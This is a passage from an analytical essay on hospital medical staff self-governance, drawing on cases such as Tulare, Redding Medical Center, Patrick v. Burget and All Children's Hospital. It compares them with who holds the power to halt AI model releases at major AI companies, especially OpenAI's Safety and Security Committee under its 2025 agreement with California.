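The most prominent test of the law came from Tulare Regional Medical Center, a public hospital in California's Central Valley. Its board, elected by local voters, had hired Healthcare Conglomerate Associates (HCCA) to run the hospital from January 2014. In January 2016 state inspectors found serious faults. The hospital could not show that it regularly evaluated its doctors or that they were qualified for their privileges. This was a real problem for the board, because reviewing doctors' competence is a central duty of a medical staff.

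On January 26 the board withdrew its recognition of the medical staff and its elected leaders, and recognised a new organisation with appointed officers and new bylaws. All the hospital's doctors except the new officers lost their active membership and received "provisional" status in a staff they had not applied to join. This account comes from the old staff's court brief, which the American Medical Association's *Lawsuit fights “existential threat” to medical staff independence* summarises.

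The California State Auditor's *Tulare Local Healthcare District* (2018) gives the board's reasons. The former chair told the auditor that several people, including HCCA's chief executive, had passed on an inspector's warning that the hospital would close unless the board replaced the staff's executive committee. The auditor found no such demand in the inspection reports or in the federal government's letter, which was dated five business days after the vote and told the hospital to correct the faults or lose its Medicare agreement. The chair had not discussed the inspection with the committee, which she said had refused to meet her in the past.

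The board may well have sincerely believed that the staff had failed. It is more doubtful that this belief was reasonable, since the board relied on second-hand warnings and did not ask the doctors for their side.

The old staff asked for an emergency order in February. Valley Voice's *March 17 Court Order In Favor of Tulare Hospital Board* (2016) contains Judge David Mathias's intended decision to refuse it. A court considering such an order weighs each side's chance of eventually winning and the harm either might suffer in the meantime. Only seven weeks after the board's vote, the judge found too little evidence that the change had harmed patients, doctors' privileges or the hospital's finances.

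He also treated the new staff as the status quo, because it was already in place when the old staff came to court. Such an order is supposed to preserve the status quo until trial, so the board gained an advantage by acting before anyone could sue. An AI company that released a model in breach of a safety rule would gain a similar advantage, and a court might not be able to undo the release at all.

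In March 2017 state inspectors reported that the board had broken its own bylaws and the state's self-governance laws, according to Valley Voice's *State Takes TRMC to Task for Medical Staff Feud* (2017). The trial began in April. The hospital district filed for bankruptcy in September, and the hospital closed in October. The American Medical Association's *Judicial Advocacy Update* (2017) noted that the doctors were still waiting for a decision in mid-November.

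The case settled in July 2018. The district agreed to reinstate the original staff, with its officers and bylaws, and to pay $300,000 towards the staff's legal costs, according to the American Medical Association's *California settlement a big win for medical staff independence*. The agreed judgment recognised that the board had violated the staff's rights under California law (California Medical Association, *Medical staff prevails in legal battle over medical staff self-governance*, 2018). By then, none of the directors who had replaced the staff were still on the board. The new directors had little reason to defend what their predecessors had done, so the settlement is weak evidence of how a court would apply the good-faith test.

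The staff regained its rights 30 months after losing them, when the hospital had been closed for nine months. The hospital reopened that October, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Shuttered California hospital reopens Oct. 15* (2018). A remedy that slow can restore an institution and may warn other boards, but it could not influence any decision the hospital made while the old staff was out of power. The case was also expensive. The AMA made the largest legal contribution in its history to it, and a staff without such allies might have given up. The $300,000 came from a bankrupt public body, not from the directors responsible.

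The doctors who left may have put more pressure on the board than the lawsuit did. The board had more trouble replacing them than it had formally replacing the medical staff. The number of active physicians fell from 79 in June 2015 to 49 a year later, and the auditor concluded that this loss contributed to the drop in patient income from $65.1 million to $60.6 million in the year to June 2016. Replacing the staff explains only part of the hospital's decline. The average number of inpatients had already fallen from 61 a day to 40 between the years ending June 2011 and June 2014, and HCCA charged $2.7 million a year for management, plus a premium on the wages of the hospital's employees.

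### What accreditors can add

An accreditor can act without waiting for a lawsuit. The Joint Commission revised its standard on medical staff bylaws, MS.01.01.01 (numbered MS.1.20 until 2009), after years of argument between doctors and hospitals. The revised version, which took effect in 2011, requires hospitals to let the staff propose bylaws directly to the board, so that an executive committee friendly to management cannot stop proposals from reaching the board.

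Under a companion standard, MS.01.01.03, neither the staff nor the board "may unilaterally amend the medical staff bylaws or rules and regulations", in the 2010 wording that Anderson quoted in his dissent. The doctors at Avera Marshall thought they had this protection. But the hospital withdrew from Joint Commission accreditation in January 2012, the same month the board announced the new bylaws. The withdrawal took effect three months before the bylaws did. Minnesota lets a hospital choose state inspection instead of accreditation, so Avera Marshall kept its licence. Whatever the hospital's reason for leaving, Anderson concluded that the standard no longer applied to it.

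An accreditation standard therefore binds a board only while the hospital needs the accreditor. Most hospitals are reluctant to leave the Commission. It accredited 88 per cent of American hospitals at the time of the case, and its approval is a convenient way to qualify for Medicare. But Avera Marshall shows that a board can avoid the standard if it will accept another inspector.

*Joint Commission Update 2026*, a presentation to hospitals (Vargas, 2026), lists MS.14.01.01, "Self-Governance and Accountability", and MS.14.02.01, "Adopting or Amending Bylaws", in its chapter outline for the Commission's 2026 manual. It also shows the number of hospital requirements falling from 1,551 to 774. The Commission appears to still regulate how bylaws change, since amendments have a separate heading, but the heading doesn't show whether the ban on one-sided amendments survived the cuts.

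The Commission's inspectors seem to spend little effort on disputes of this kind. The 2,076 hospital inspections that Vargas counts for 2025 produced 65,540 findings, of which 1,638 concerned the medical staff standards. The most common of these was a failure to follow the staff's bylaws or policies, and the examples are mostly incomplete patient histories, late signatures and missing notes. None of the ten most common findings concerned a board that had changed the bylaws by itself. Such changes may be rare, or inspectors who mainly review records may not notice them.

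Accreditation standards have also given doctors an argument against the federal government. In June 2025 The Guardian reported that Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals had removed political affiliation and marital status from the grounds on which their medical staff bylaws prohibited discrimination. The department described the change as a formality to comply with an executive order, and said all eligible veterans would still receive care. The AMA had no power to enforce Joint Commission standards, but its delegates responded by urging the department to submit bylaw changes to the medical staff for approval, as those standards require.

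### The vote on merging medical staffs

Doctors have a stronger position when medical staffs in the same company consider merging, because a federal rule lets each hospital's staff vote on it. If the members accept a merger, the combined staff's bylaws must tell them that they can later vote to leave. The Joint Commission has a separate standard for these combined staffs, MS.14.03.01.

The merger vote comes closest to true entrenchment among the protections in this section. A federal regulation requires it, so a board cannot remove it by amending the hospital's own documents or changing accreditors. The doctors can refuse a merger without proving that it would harm patients or getting a judge's permission.

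The vote is still only as independent as the voters, and a board that could choose them would have little need to override the result. In Tulare, the board's new rules barred the displaced doctors from voting on medical staff matters or holding office.

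## Where medical self-government fails

A medical staff can have secure bylaws, elected officers and a vote, and still fail the hospital's patients. Its members may leave a dangerous colleague alone, as in a heart programme in California, where managers also ignored warnings. They may use peer review to get rid of a competitor, as in the case of a surgeon who sued in Oregon. Or they may raise the alarm and be ignored by management, as at a children's hospital in Florida. All three cases are well documented.

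### A review committee that rarely met

Redding Medical Center was a 269-bed hospital in northern California owned by Tenet Healthcare, a for-profit chain. Chae Hyun Moon, its chief cardiologist, and Fidel Realyvasquez, its leading heart surgeon, ran a heart programme much busier than a rural community of about 90,000 people seemed to need. Eichenwald (2003), in *How One Hospital Benefited on Questionable Operations*, reported that Moon headed the committee responsible for peer review of his own programme. According to court records, the committee rarely if ever met. Moon also sat on the hospital's board, to which the medical staff answered.

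Moon was quick to recommend catheterisation, in which a doctor passes a small tube through a blood vessel to examine the heart. In the year to June 2002 he billed Medicare for 876 catheterisations of the left side of the heart, at least four times as many as any other cardiologist in northern California. A high number of procedures is not in itself proof of bad care, but some of Moon's colleagues had more specific doubts.

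Patrick Campbell, an internist, joined the hospital in 1993. That year a surgeon called him to argue that one of his patients did not need the heart operation Moon had recommended. Moon's view prevailed, the same surgeon operated, and the patient died of complications some months later. After another patient had heart surgery in 1995, Campbell checked her chart and found none of the evidence of serious disease that Realyvasquez had described. He took his concerns to the chief executive, who told him to mind his own business, according to papers that federal investigators obtained.

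In 1997 Campbell and three other doctors asked the next chief executive for an independent review of the cardiology programme. He said he would have to ask Tenet's lawyers whether one would breach patient confidentiality. Another cardiologist later made the same request to the next two chief executives, but no review took place. The doctor who spoke for the group in 1997 did not believe the later accusations against Moon, so a colleague could want a review without deciding Moon was guilty.

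The medical staff is responsible for reviewing doctors' work, so these doctors should not have needed the chief executive's help to get a review. Because Moon ran the committee, they probably saw no better option.

The people who could have ordered a review also profited from the procedures. Administrators' pay rose when the hospital's profits exceeded Tenet's expectations. The hospital made $94 million before tax in the year to June 2002, more than any other Tenet hospital in California, while a larger competitor nearby made about $5 million. According to former administrators, Realyvasquez set the price of his own contract in about 1997. Moon was reputed to have helped get a chief executive dismissed. He formally answered to the hospital, but its managers depended on him. An AI company would create a similar conflict if it paid its safety staff more when the models they had cleared sold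 well.

The larger competitor, Mercy Medical Center, also admitted Moon's patients, and its medical staff did act. In 1996 a patient there had a stroke during a catheterisation by Moon and died soon afterwards. Staff in the catheterisation laboratory complained, and the hospital's medical division ruled that another doctor must monitor Moon's work. Moon objected that he had alerted the patient's other doctors, and the division reduced the requirement to monitoring of two cases and a letter in his file. He then announced in a newspaper advertisement that he would stop admitting patients to Mercy, and sued the hospital for defamation. A court later dismissed the suit. Mercy's doctors had less to lose from Moon's departure than Redding's managers did, but the doctors still softened their decision when he resisted.

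The procedures stopped because of a patient. In 2002 Moon told John Corapi, a Catholic priest, that he needed an emergency triple bypass. Corapi went to Las Vegas for the operation, where a cardiologist asked what needed bypassing. A friend of Corapi's contacted the FBI after failing to get the hospital to act, and federal agents raided the hospital that autumn.

Tenet paid the government $54 million in August 2003 without admitting wrongdoing. The federal health department's inspector general then moved to exclude the hospital from Medicare over unnecessary and substandard heart procedures between 1999 and 2002. The inspector general had never before begun to exclude a hospital on such grounds, and held off only because Tenet agreed to sell the hospital, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *OIG and Tenet Healthcare Corporation Reach Divestiture Agreement*. In December 2004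 Tenet announced a $395 million fund to settle with more than 769 heart patients and their families, according to California Healthline's *Tenet Physicians Settle Case Over Unnecessary Heart Procedures*.

In November 2005, four doctors agreed to pay a further $32.5 million, much of it from their insurer (American Medical News, 2005). Moon and Realyvasquez also agreed never again to perform heart procedures on patients in several government programmes. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges, and the doctors continued to deny wrongdoing. Because these cases ended in settlements, no trial established how many of the operations were unnecessary. The failure of peer review is easier to establish because it does not depend on that number.

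### Peer review against a competitor

Astoria, Oregon, had about 10,000 people and one hospital. Most of the hospital's medical staff worked for a private group practice, the Astoria Clinic. Timothy Patrick, a surgeon, joined the clinic as an employee in 1972. A year later he turned down a partnership and opened his own competing practice.

The clinic's doctors then avoided Patrick, according to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Patrick v. Burget* (1988). They sent patients to surgeons up to 50 miles away, even when the clinic had no general surgeon of its own. They often refused to give him second opinions or to cover for him when he was away, yet criticised him for lacking both.

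In 1979 a partner in the clinic complained to the hospital's executive committee that Patrick had left a patient with a newly hired associate, who then left the patient unattended. The committee referred this and other cases to the state medical board. Another partner in the clinic chaired the board's investigating committee and drafted the reprimand the board issued. When Patrick challenged the reprimand in court, the board withdrew it.

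Two years later, a surgeon from the clinic asked the executive committee to review Patrick's privileges, and the committee voted to recommend ending them. Patrick demanded a hearing. The partner who had made the 1979 complaint chaired the hearing panel, whose members refused to testify about any personal bias against Patrick. He resigned before the panel decided rather than risk losing his privileges.

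Patrick sued the clinic's partners under federal antitrust law. The judge told the jurors they could find for him only if the partners had specifically intended to injure or destroy competition. They found for him and awarded $650,000, which the judge tripled as the law required. An appeals court found substantial evidence of bad faith but reversed the judgment because it thought Oregon's supervision of peer review made the partners immune.

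The Supreme Court disagreed and removed the immunity. Private parties can be exempt from antitrust law if they carry out a state policy under the state's active supervision, but no Oregon official had the power to overturn a hospital's decision on privileges. The state health division could make sure a hospital had a review procedure, but could not correct an abusive result. The jury made the finding about the partners' motives, and the justices did not decide that question themselves.

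Patrick's competitors may have had justified complaints about his care despite the evidence of bad motives. The associate may really have left a patient unattended. But when accusers also run the hearing, nobody outside the group can tell which complaints are justified. Under an American Medical Association policy meant to prevent this, a staff should suspend doctors in an emergency only for patients' safety, "never for purposes of punishment, retaliation or strategic advantage", and reviewers should follow rules on disclosing conflicts of interest. Each staff writes its own disclosure rules, however, so they would be little help in a town where one clinic's doctors are a majority.

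The usual reply is that Patrick's case was extreme. LSU Law's *Law and the Physician* (1993) uses it as an example of hard cases making bad law, and points out that the Health Care Quality Improvement Act protects properly conducted peer review whether or not a state supervises it. Congress passed the Act in 1986, after the events in Astoria. A reviewer who tries to establish the facts and reasonably believes that a restriction will improve care therefore has much less to fear from a lawsuit than the clinic's partners did.

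Most adverse reviews plausibly concern real problems, but reliable figures on abuse are hard to find. Lawsuits are a poor measure of how often it happens, because doctors who have lost privileges have a strong reason to allege bad faith, and those who resign quietly or cannot afford to sue leave no public case. The National Practitioner Data Bank, the federal register of actions against doctors, also does not record whether the reviewers were honest.

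Preventing this abuse can also make a staff more passive. The clinic's partners argued that doctors would stop taking part in peer review if they risked antitrust damages, and the Court replied that Congress should deal with that problem. A surgeon deciding whether to criticise a powerful colleague may think first about being sued, as Moon sued Mercy. Stronger legal protection makes honest reviewers more willing to act, but dishonest ones become harder to punish.

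### Warnings that did not stop the surgery

Johns Hopkins, a health system based in Baltimore, took over All Children's Hospital in St Petersburg, Florida, in 2011. The hospital had one of the state's best surgery programmes for children with heart defects, and its new leaders wanted to expand the programme. *Heartbroken*, a Tampa Bay Times investigation published in November 2018, reported that nearly one in ten of the hospital's heart surgery patients died in 2017, three times the rate in 2015.

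The numbers behind that rate are small. The newspaper's cautious method identified 83 patients in 2017, while the hospital counted 106. At least eight children died that year, which even on the hospital's count would be about 7.5 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent of children who had such surgery across Florida. Other measures also worsened. Compared with patients elsewhere in the state, the hospital's patients were five times as likely to have their wounds split open and three times as likely to develop sepsis.

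Late in 2015, four physician assistants who worked in the operating theatre met their supervisor and the chief of surgery, described operations that had gone badly and questioned the skill of two of the surgeons. In December they raised their concerns again in front of the surgeons, the department's leaders and the head of human resources. The two surgeons kept operating after these complaints. Four other members of the unit told the newspaper that they had also reported worries about patients' safety in 2015 or 2016.

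The unit's longest-serving surgeon had consistently good results. After he disagreed with the chief of surgery about changes to the programme, the hospital demoted him and then pushed him out in June 2016. Over the next six months, only the two criticised surgeons operated, and the unit had its highest death rate in eight years.

Elise Riddle, a cardiologist, chaired the programme's quality improvement committee. She later testified that even she could not get comprehensive data on the programme's results, and that "essentially all cardiologists were forbidden from looking at our outcomes data". Her committee was responsible for quality and led by a doctor, but it could not compare the surgeons' results. Riddle left in 2016, as did all four physician assistants.

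Managers responded slowly and only in part. In early 2017 the hospital began sending heart patients under a month old to other hospitals. Yet in May its president, Jonathan Ellen, announced plans to expand the programme and promoted one of the two surgeons to co-director. Later that year the other surgeon agreed with Ellen to stop operating there. A team from Texas Children's Hospital reviewed the unit in November 2017, but Ellen refused to release its report. Heart surgery did not stop entirely until October 2018, almost three years after the first meeting with the physician assistants.

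The unit brought in a lot of money. Heart surgery patients made up less than 3 per cent of the hospital's admissions but 13 to 17 per cent of its billing in most recent years. Ellen said safety and quality drove the hospital's decisions, and he did not know how much the programme earned.

The accounts of the 2015 meetings are weaker evidence than the rest, because they come from people who feared for their careers and spoke anonymously. But the hospital did not dispute the newspaper's reporting, and Johns Hopkins later accepted much of the criticism. Its own review found that care in the unit had harmed 13 patients. Kevin Sowers, the health system's president, said the hospital's leaders had known of problems and had not properly told the board (The Daily Beast, *Florida Children's Hospital Says 13 Heart Surgery Patients Were Hurt by Care*).

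Ellen resigned in December 2018. He had been president, vice dean and physician-in-chief at the same time, according to WUSF's *All Children's Hospital Top Leaders Resign After Investigation* (2018). The hospital's president was himself a doctor, so the conflict was not simply between doctors and lay administrators. He also held the most senior medical post, which therefore could not serve as a check on him.

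The hospital also did not override a formal decision by its medical staff. The warnings in the Times investigation went to supervisors, human resources and an ombudsman, but the medical staff's own reviews should have found the problem without them. Federal inspectors visited in January 2019 and gave the hospital a deadline to correct its faults or lose federal funding, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *13 patients harmed by care at Johns Hopkins All Children's, system says*. The inspectors found that the hospital kept no figures on deaths or unplanned repeat operations for individual doctors. In the previous year, the board had approved every reappointment that the medical executive committee recommended. Because those recommendations were not based on results, the board could follow the rules exactly and still learn nothing about its surgeons.

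Johns Hopkins hired the law firm Gibson Dunn to investigate, and the firm conducted 126 interviews. Its *JHACH Investigation Recommendations* (2019) advised the hospital to separate the posts of physician-in-chief and president, have senior doctors report to the physician-in-chief, and bring in reviewers from outside a doctor's own department. It also recommended that the medical executive committee get time with the board's safety committee, and that the president not control the safety committee's agenda. Credentialing staff were to disregard whether a doctor already had an employment contract, which suggests that the hospital could hire doctors before checking their competence.

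### Why a board can be liable for a passive staff

American law gives a hospital's board a reason to intervene when its medical staff does too little. The leading case began on November 5, 1960, when Dorrence Darling, aged 18, broke his leg in a college football game. The doctor on emergency duty at Charleston Community Memorial Hospital in Illinois put the leg in a plaster cast. Darling's toes became swollen and dark, then cold and numb. The doctor cut the cast open in stages over the next few days, but Darling stayed at the hospital for two weeks before moving to one in St Louis. Surgeons there operated several times but had to amputate the leg below the knee.

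In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the hospital argued that it had no legal power to override a doctor's treatment of a patient because only a licensed person may practise medicine. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected this defence. Nobody disputed that the hospital had failed to review the doctor's work or require a second opinion, and the court held that a jury could reasonably call this negligent. The court also faulted the nursing, because skilled nurses would have recognised the danger to the patient's leg, told the doctor and, if he did nothing, gone to the hospital authorities. Darling, the patient, received $110,000 from the hospital and $40,000 from the doctor.

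Under the ruling, a hospital can avoid this kind of negligence by making sure that a competent doctor examines a case that is going wrong. Administrators do not have to treat patients themselves. The jury could consider accreditation standards, state licensing rules and the hospital's own bylaws when deciding what the hospital should have done, although none of these settled the question by itself. If a hospital adopted rules on peer review and ignored them, future plaintiffs could therefore use those rules as evidence against it.

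Wiet (2005), in *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital and Its Legacy*, called the *Darling* decision the "Big Bang" of hospital liability. Courts had previously held hospitals responsible for medical mistakes only in narrow circumstances. *Darling* made hospitals directly responsible for their own failures to supervise doctors, even doctors they did not employ. Wiet, a former general counsel of a Chicago hospital, thought that compliance with accreditation standards improved greatly as a result, if only because hospitals feared being sued. He offered no measurements to support this judgement.

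Liability did not prevent the failures in Redding and St Petersburg, which came decades later. One reason is that it takes effect slowly. Tenet's two settlements came to $449 million, almost five times what the Redding hospital earned before tax in its best-documented year, but the company paid nothing until after the federal raid. Another is that patients have to know something went wrong before they can sue. None of the parents who lost children at All Children's had sued by the time the newspaper published its investigation. The hospital had sent one baby home with a surgical needle in her chest without telling her parents.

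Boards that want more control for other reasons can also cite the threat of liability to justify rewriting the staff's bylaws. Justice Anderson used the same justification in the Avera Marshall case.

### Doctors as employees

Hospitals and other corporate entities employed 82 per cent of American doctors in January 2026 (Physicians Advocacy Institute, *PAI-Avalere Health Report on Physician Employment Trends and Practice Acquisitions*), up from 52 per cent at the start of 2018 (Becker's ASC Review, *Only 1 in 5 physicians is independent*). Hospitals employed 59.7 per cent and other corporate entities 22.3 per cent (Today's Hospitalist, 2026).

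These figures probably overstate the change, because the method may count some companies that doctors own as corporate employers. The AMA's *Physician Practice Benchmark Survey*, based on doctors' own responses, found many more of them in private practice, though their share fell from 60.1 per cent in 2012 to 42.2 per cent in 2024. In 2024, 34.5 per cent of doctors worked for practices that hospitals owned, and another 12.2 per cent worked for a hospital directly or under contract. Private equity firms owned the practices of 6.5 per cent, up from 4.5 per cent two years earlier, according to the AMA's *Smaller share of doctors in private practice than ever before*. Despite their different estimates, both sources show a large move into employment.

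Managers can bypass the medical staff when the hospital employs the doctor. A hospital normally has to go through peer review to remove an independent surgeon. But the lawyer Elizabeth Snelson says in the AMA's *Before inking hospital employment, check the medical staff bylaws* that "an employee can get fired on Tuesday just because it's Tuesday", if the contract allows it. Some contracts also end a doctor's privileges when the job ends. The Credentialing Resource Center's *Medical staff bylaws and employment agreements* offers sample bylaw wording under which an employment contract "shall supersede these bylaws". If a medical staff adopts this wording, its procedures no longer fully protect its employed members.

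All Children's replaced private practitioners with employees in the years before its heart unit declined. The head of the private group that had provided its critical care blamed the loss of an experienced team, although he had an interest in saying so. Gibson Dunn recommended that hospitals monitor quality more closely whenever they make this change. A hospital that makes it loses doctors who work well together and who can disagree with it without risking their jobs, so the advice makes sense whichever loss explains the decline.

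Private practice creates conflicts of its own. The doctors who reviewed Patrick were independent of the hospital but competed with him for patients. Moon's power at Redding came from the income he brought in. A salary, especially one that does not depend on the number of procedures, can remove a doctor's reason to drive out competitors or perform unnecessary operations. But it also makes the doctor more dependent on the employer. AI companies' safety staff are employees too, so they would need protection from that dependence.

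One response is shared governance, in which doctors and the board make some decisions together. *Medical staff bylaws and shared governance* (McBride and Richman, 2025), an editorial in the AMA's journal, *JAMA*, discusses the subject. A detailed version in AMA policy would give elected representatives of the medical staff a vote on the hospital's board, and would send disputes to a process in which the two sides have equal representation. The argument for this is that doctors see problems in care before directors do, and a vote gives them more influence than a consultation twice a year.

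Redding shows why those representatives need to be chosen carefully, because Moon already sat on the board while he headed the review of his own work. The AMA's policy would require candidates to disclose their financial interests to the medical staff before the election, which would help if the voters did not share those interests.

### Effects on patients

These cases cannot show whether self-government makes patients safer on average. They became public because something went wrong, whereas a medical staff that stops a dangerous surgeon seldom makes the news. Researchers would also struggle to find a comparison group, since every hospital in Medicare must have a medical staff. They would have to compare stronger and weaker forms of self-government, for example at a hospital before and after its board took control of the bylaws, and separate the effects of self-government from those of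 money, staffing and the patients' illnesses. That would be hard at Tulare, where the hospital was already losing patients before the board replaced the staff.

GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that at least 47 per cent of doctors worked for or had ties to hospital systems in 2024, up from less than 30 per cent in 2012. The studies it reviewed suggest that quality of care stays the same or falls after such consolidation. These findings do not support the idea that hospital ownership improves care, but they do not isolate the effect of self-government, because consolidation also changes prices, referrals and where patients receive treatment.

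Studies that compare hospitals run by doctors with hospitals run by other managers also don't measure medical self-government. A chief executive with a medical degree may understand clinical risks better, but still holds management's power and answers for the hospital's finances. All Children's would count as doctor-led in such a study, although Gibson Dunn recommended ending its president's double role.

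## Who can stop an AI release today

At most leading AI companies, the executives who run the business also decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI is an exception, because a committee of its nonprofit parent can halt a release against management's wishes. Anthropic has an independent trust that helps choose the company's directors but has no direct say over any model.

### Six companies compared

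Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have published frameworks for handling the most severe risks from their models. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, the company prepares a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. General release can go ahead only after a governance body finds the case adequate. That body can block a release, but it is part of the company's management structure.

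Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from February 2025, gives the final decision to the executive officers responsible for AI governance or their delegates, after the officers receive test results and a recommendation. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, gives the decision to a leadership team, which can approve the release, ask for more tests or require stronger safeguards. The Risk Management Framework that xAI published in August 2025 provides for a "risk owner" for each major danger but does not identify who approves a release.

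The table uses these versions, with OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules from 2025 and OpenAI's agreement with California. Any company's board can order its executives to hold back a model, so the last column lists only bodies with a specific power over releases.

| Company | Who advises or proposes | Who decides | Who has a release veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outside experts advise; the Safety Advisory Group proposes | The chief executive or a delegate | The Safety and Security Committee |
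| Anthropic | Internal and outside reviewers advise | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Nobody |
| Google DeepMind | Staff propose, through a safety case | An internal governance body | Nobody |
| Microsoft | Staff propose | Executive officers or their delegates | Nobody |
| Meta | Research teams, product teams and other reviewers advise | A leadership team | Nobody |
| xAI | Risk owners advise | Not specified | Nobody |

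### OpenAI's two safety bodies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its Safety and Security Committee have similar names but very different powers. The Preparedness Framework lets the Safety Advisory Group approve threat models, descriptions of how a model could contribute to a disaster, so the group has some control over what testers look for. But it only makes recommendations about releases, and an appendix to the framework makes the chief executive or a designee responsible for the final decision.

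The Safety and Security Committee consists of directors of the nonprofit. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The members do this work part-time and depend on employees for most of what they know about a model.

It is unclear how OpenAI now organises the employees who do the testing. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), so the OECD's account of the team's dissolution is contested.

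### The agreement with California

Until October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit directly controlled the business. That month the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, could have challenged the change. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27, sets out the promises OpenAI made in return for California's agreement not to object.

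The memorandum requires the company and the nonprofit to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards and can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

This power is better protected than the two-thirds vote that the doctors at Avera Marshall thought they had. The company cannot withdraw it alone, because the nonprofit is the other party to the contract. The nonprofit's board might agree to weaken it, but the memorandum requires notice to the attorney general, though not consent, before any material change to the committee's authority. The memorandum also commits OpenAI to keeping the committee's power to halt releases, so the attorney general could sue if the board abolished that power. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's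 written agreement.

The company's charter must also require its directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The rule also covers the committee's decisions. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (broadly, AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) benefits all of humanity.

The rule restricts directors' motives more clearly than their decisions. A director who wants an early release can argue that people will benefit from the model sooner, or that a less careful company will otherwise take the lead. Both are arguments about the mission, even if the director is also thinking about revenue. A court would probably need internal messages or minutes to establish that money had determined the decision.

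Much also depends on which decisions count as "safety and security". In South Dakota, the board of Avera St. Luke's defeated its surgeons by presenting the closure of its medical staff as a business decision. OpenAI's management could similarly describe a launch date or a price cut as commercial, even if it affected how many people could misuse a model. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the company's original plan, welcomed the approval right in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) but pointed out that outsiders could not tell how far it reached. The memorandum leaves some of the committee's powers to be defined by an unpublished document that the nonprofit's board adopted in September 2024.

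The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can observe all meetings of the board and its committees. The chair also receives the information the company's directors regularly get, and anything else they receive about safety and security. The company must give the nonprofit the staff, models and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

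Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum is between the attorney general and the nonprofit, so an OpenAI employee who thought the company had ignored the committee would have no clear right to sue under it. The nonprofit could enforce its separate contract with the company. Not For Private Gain argues that the law would also let the attorney general act against the nonprofit's directors if they allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons.

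A lawsuit might still come too late. The memorandum requires advance notice to the attorney general when the committee's authority changes, but not when the company is about to release a model over the committee's objection. Unless someone warned the attorney general, the model could be public before any judge heard the case.

### Two requests for delay

The best public evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript. Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" of models. Many other times, the committee asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. Kolter said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

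The testimony shows that the committee reviews at least some models before release and that its objections can delay a release. Kolter testified under oath, which makes his account stronger evidence than a company announcement. His testimony does not establish what would happen in a serious dispute. Management complied with both requests, perhaps because the delays were short or because it had its own doubts. OpenAI has not disclosed the dates, the models or the committee's reasons.

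Informal delays may matter more than formal ones. A committee that will not finish its review until it has the data can delay a launch without accusing anyone of recklessness. The president of a hospital's medical staff has similar influence over temporary privileges. But this works only if management treats the committee's review as a condition of release and the members know which data to ask for.

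### The critics' case and what has changed

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain assessed how well OpenAI had kept its promises. Its authors are lawyers and policy advocates at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, two groups that want closer oversight of the company. Citing Kolter's testimony, they accepted that OpenAI had complied with the provision on halting releases, but they criticized the committee's capacity and independence.

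They found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help the committee oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified in the same trial that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". The committee could ask to use the company's employees under the resources provision, and may already do so privately. If it does not, the nonprofit's board is partly to blame, because it makes the final decision on what resources are reasonable. The nonprofit has relied on the company's staff before, when a deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company signed the memorandum for the nonprofit.

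The criticism about overlapping boards is easier to verify. When the assessment appeared, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter was also a director of the company, so the committee's other members oversaw a company they also helped to run. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY had joined both boards in July. Both banks are OpenAI customers. A director who sits on both boards may understand the business better, but has to put shareholders' interests aside on questions of safety.

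The memorandum required that, by late October 2026, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board. On September 9 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He led OpenAI's alignment work from 2017 to 2021 and then advised the federal government on testing AI models. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee. According to the Foundation's announcement, he would be only a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would be a director of both organisations.

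Christiano is unlikely to defer to management out of ignorance or optimism. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated a 4 per cent risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI over the next year. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also urged people to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

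His appointment met the deadline but left most of the overlap in place. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, reported that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on the company's board. It concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but had not fulfilled its purpose. Even a committee with a majority of independent members would not be wholly secure, because a board can normally change who sits on its committees.

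The nonprofit also has a financial interest in OpenAI's growth. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring and close to $200 billion by September 2026. It will receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this could bias the committee towards speed. The money would go to charitable work, not to the directors, so the incentive is weaker than the bonuses at Redding Medical Center. It could still persuade a director that a profitable release would help the mission.

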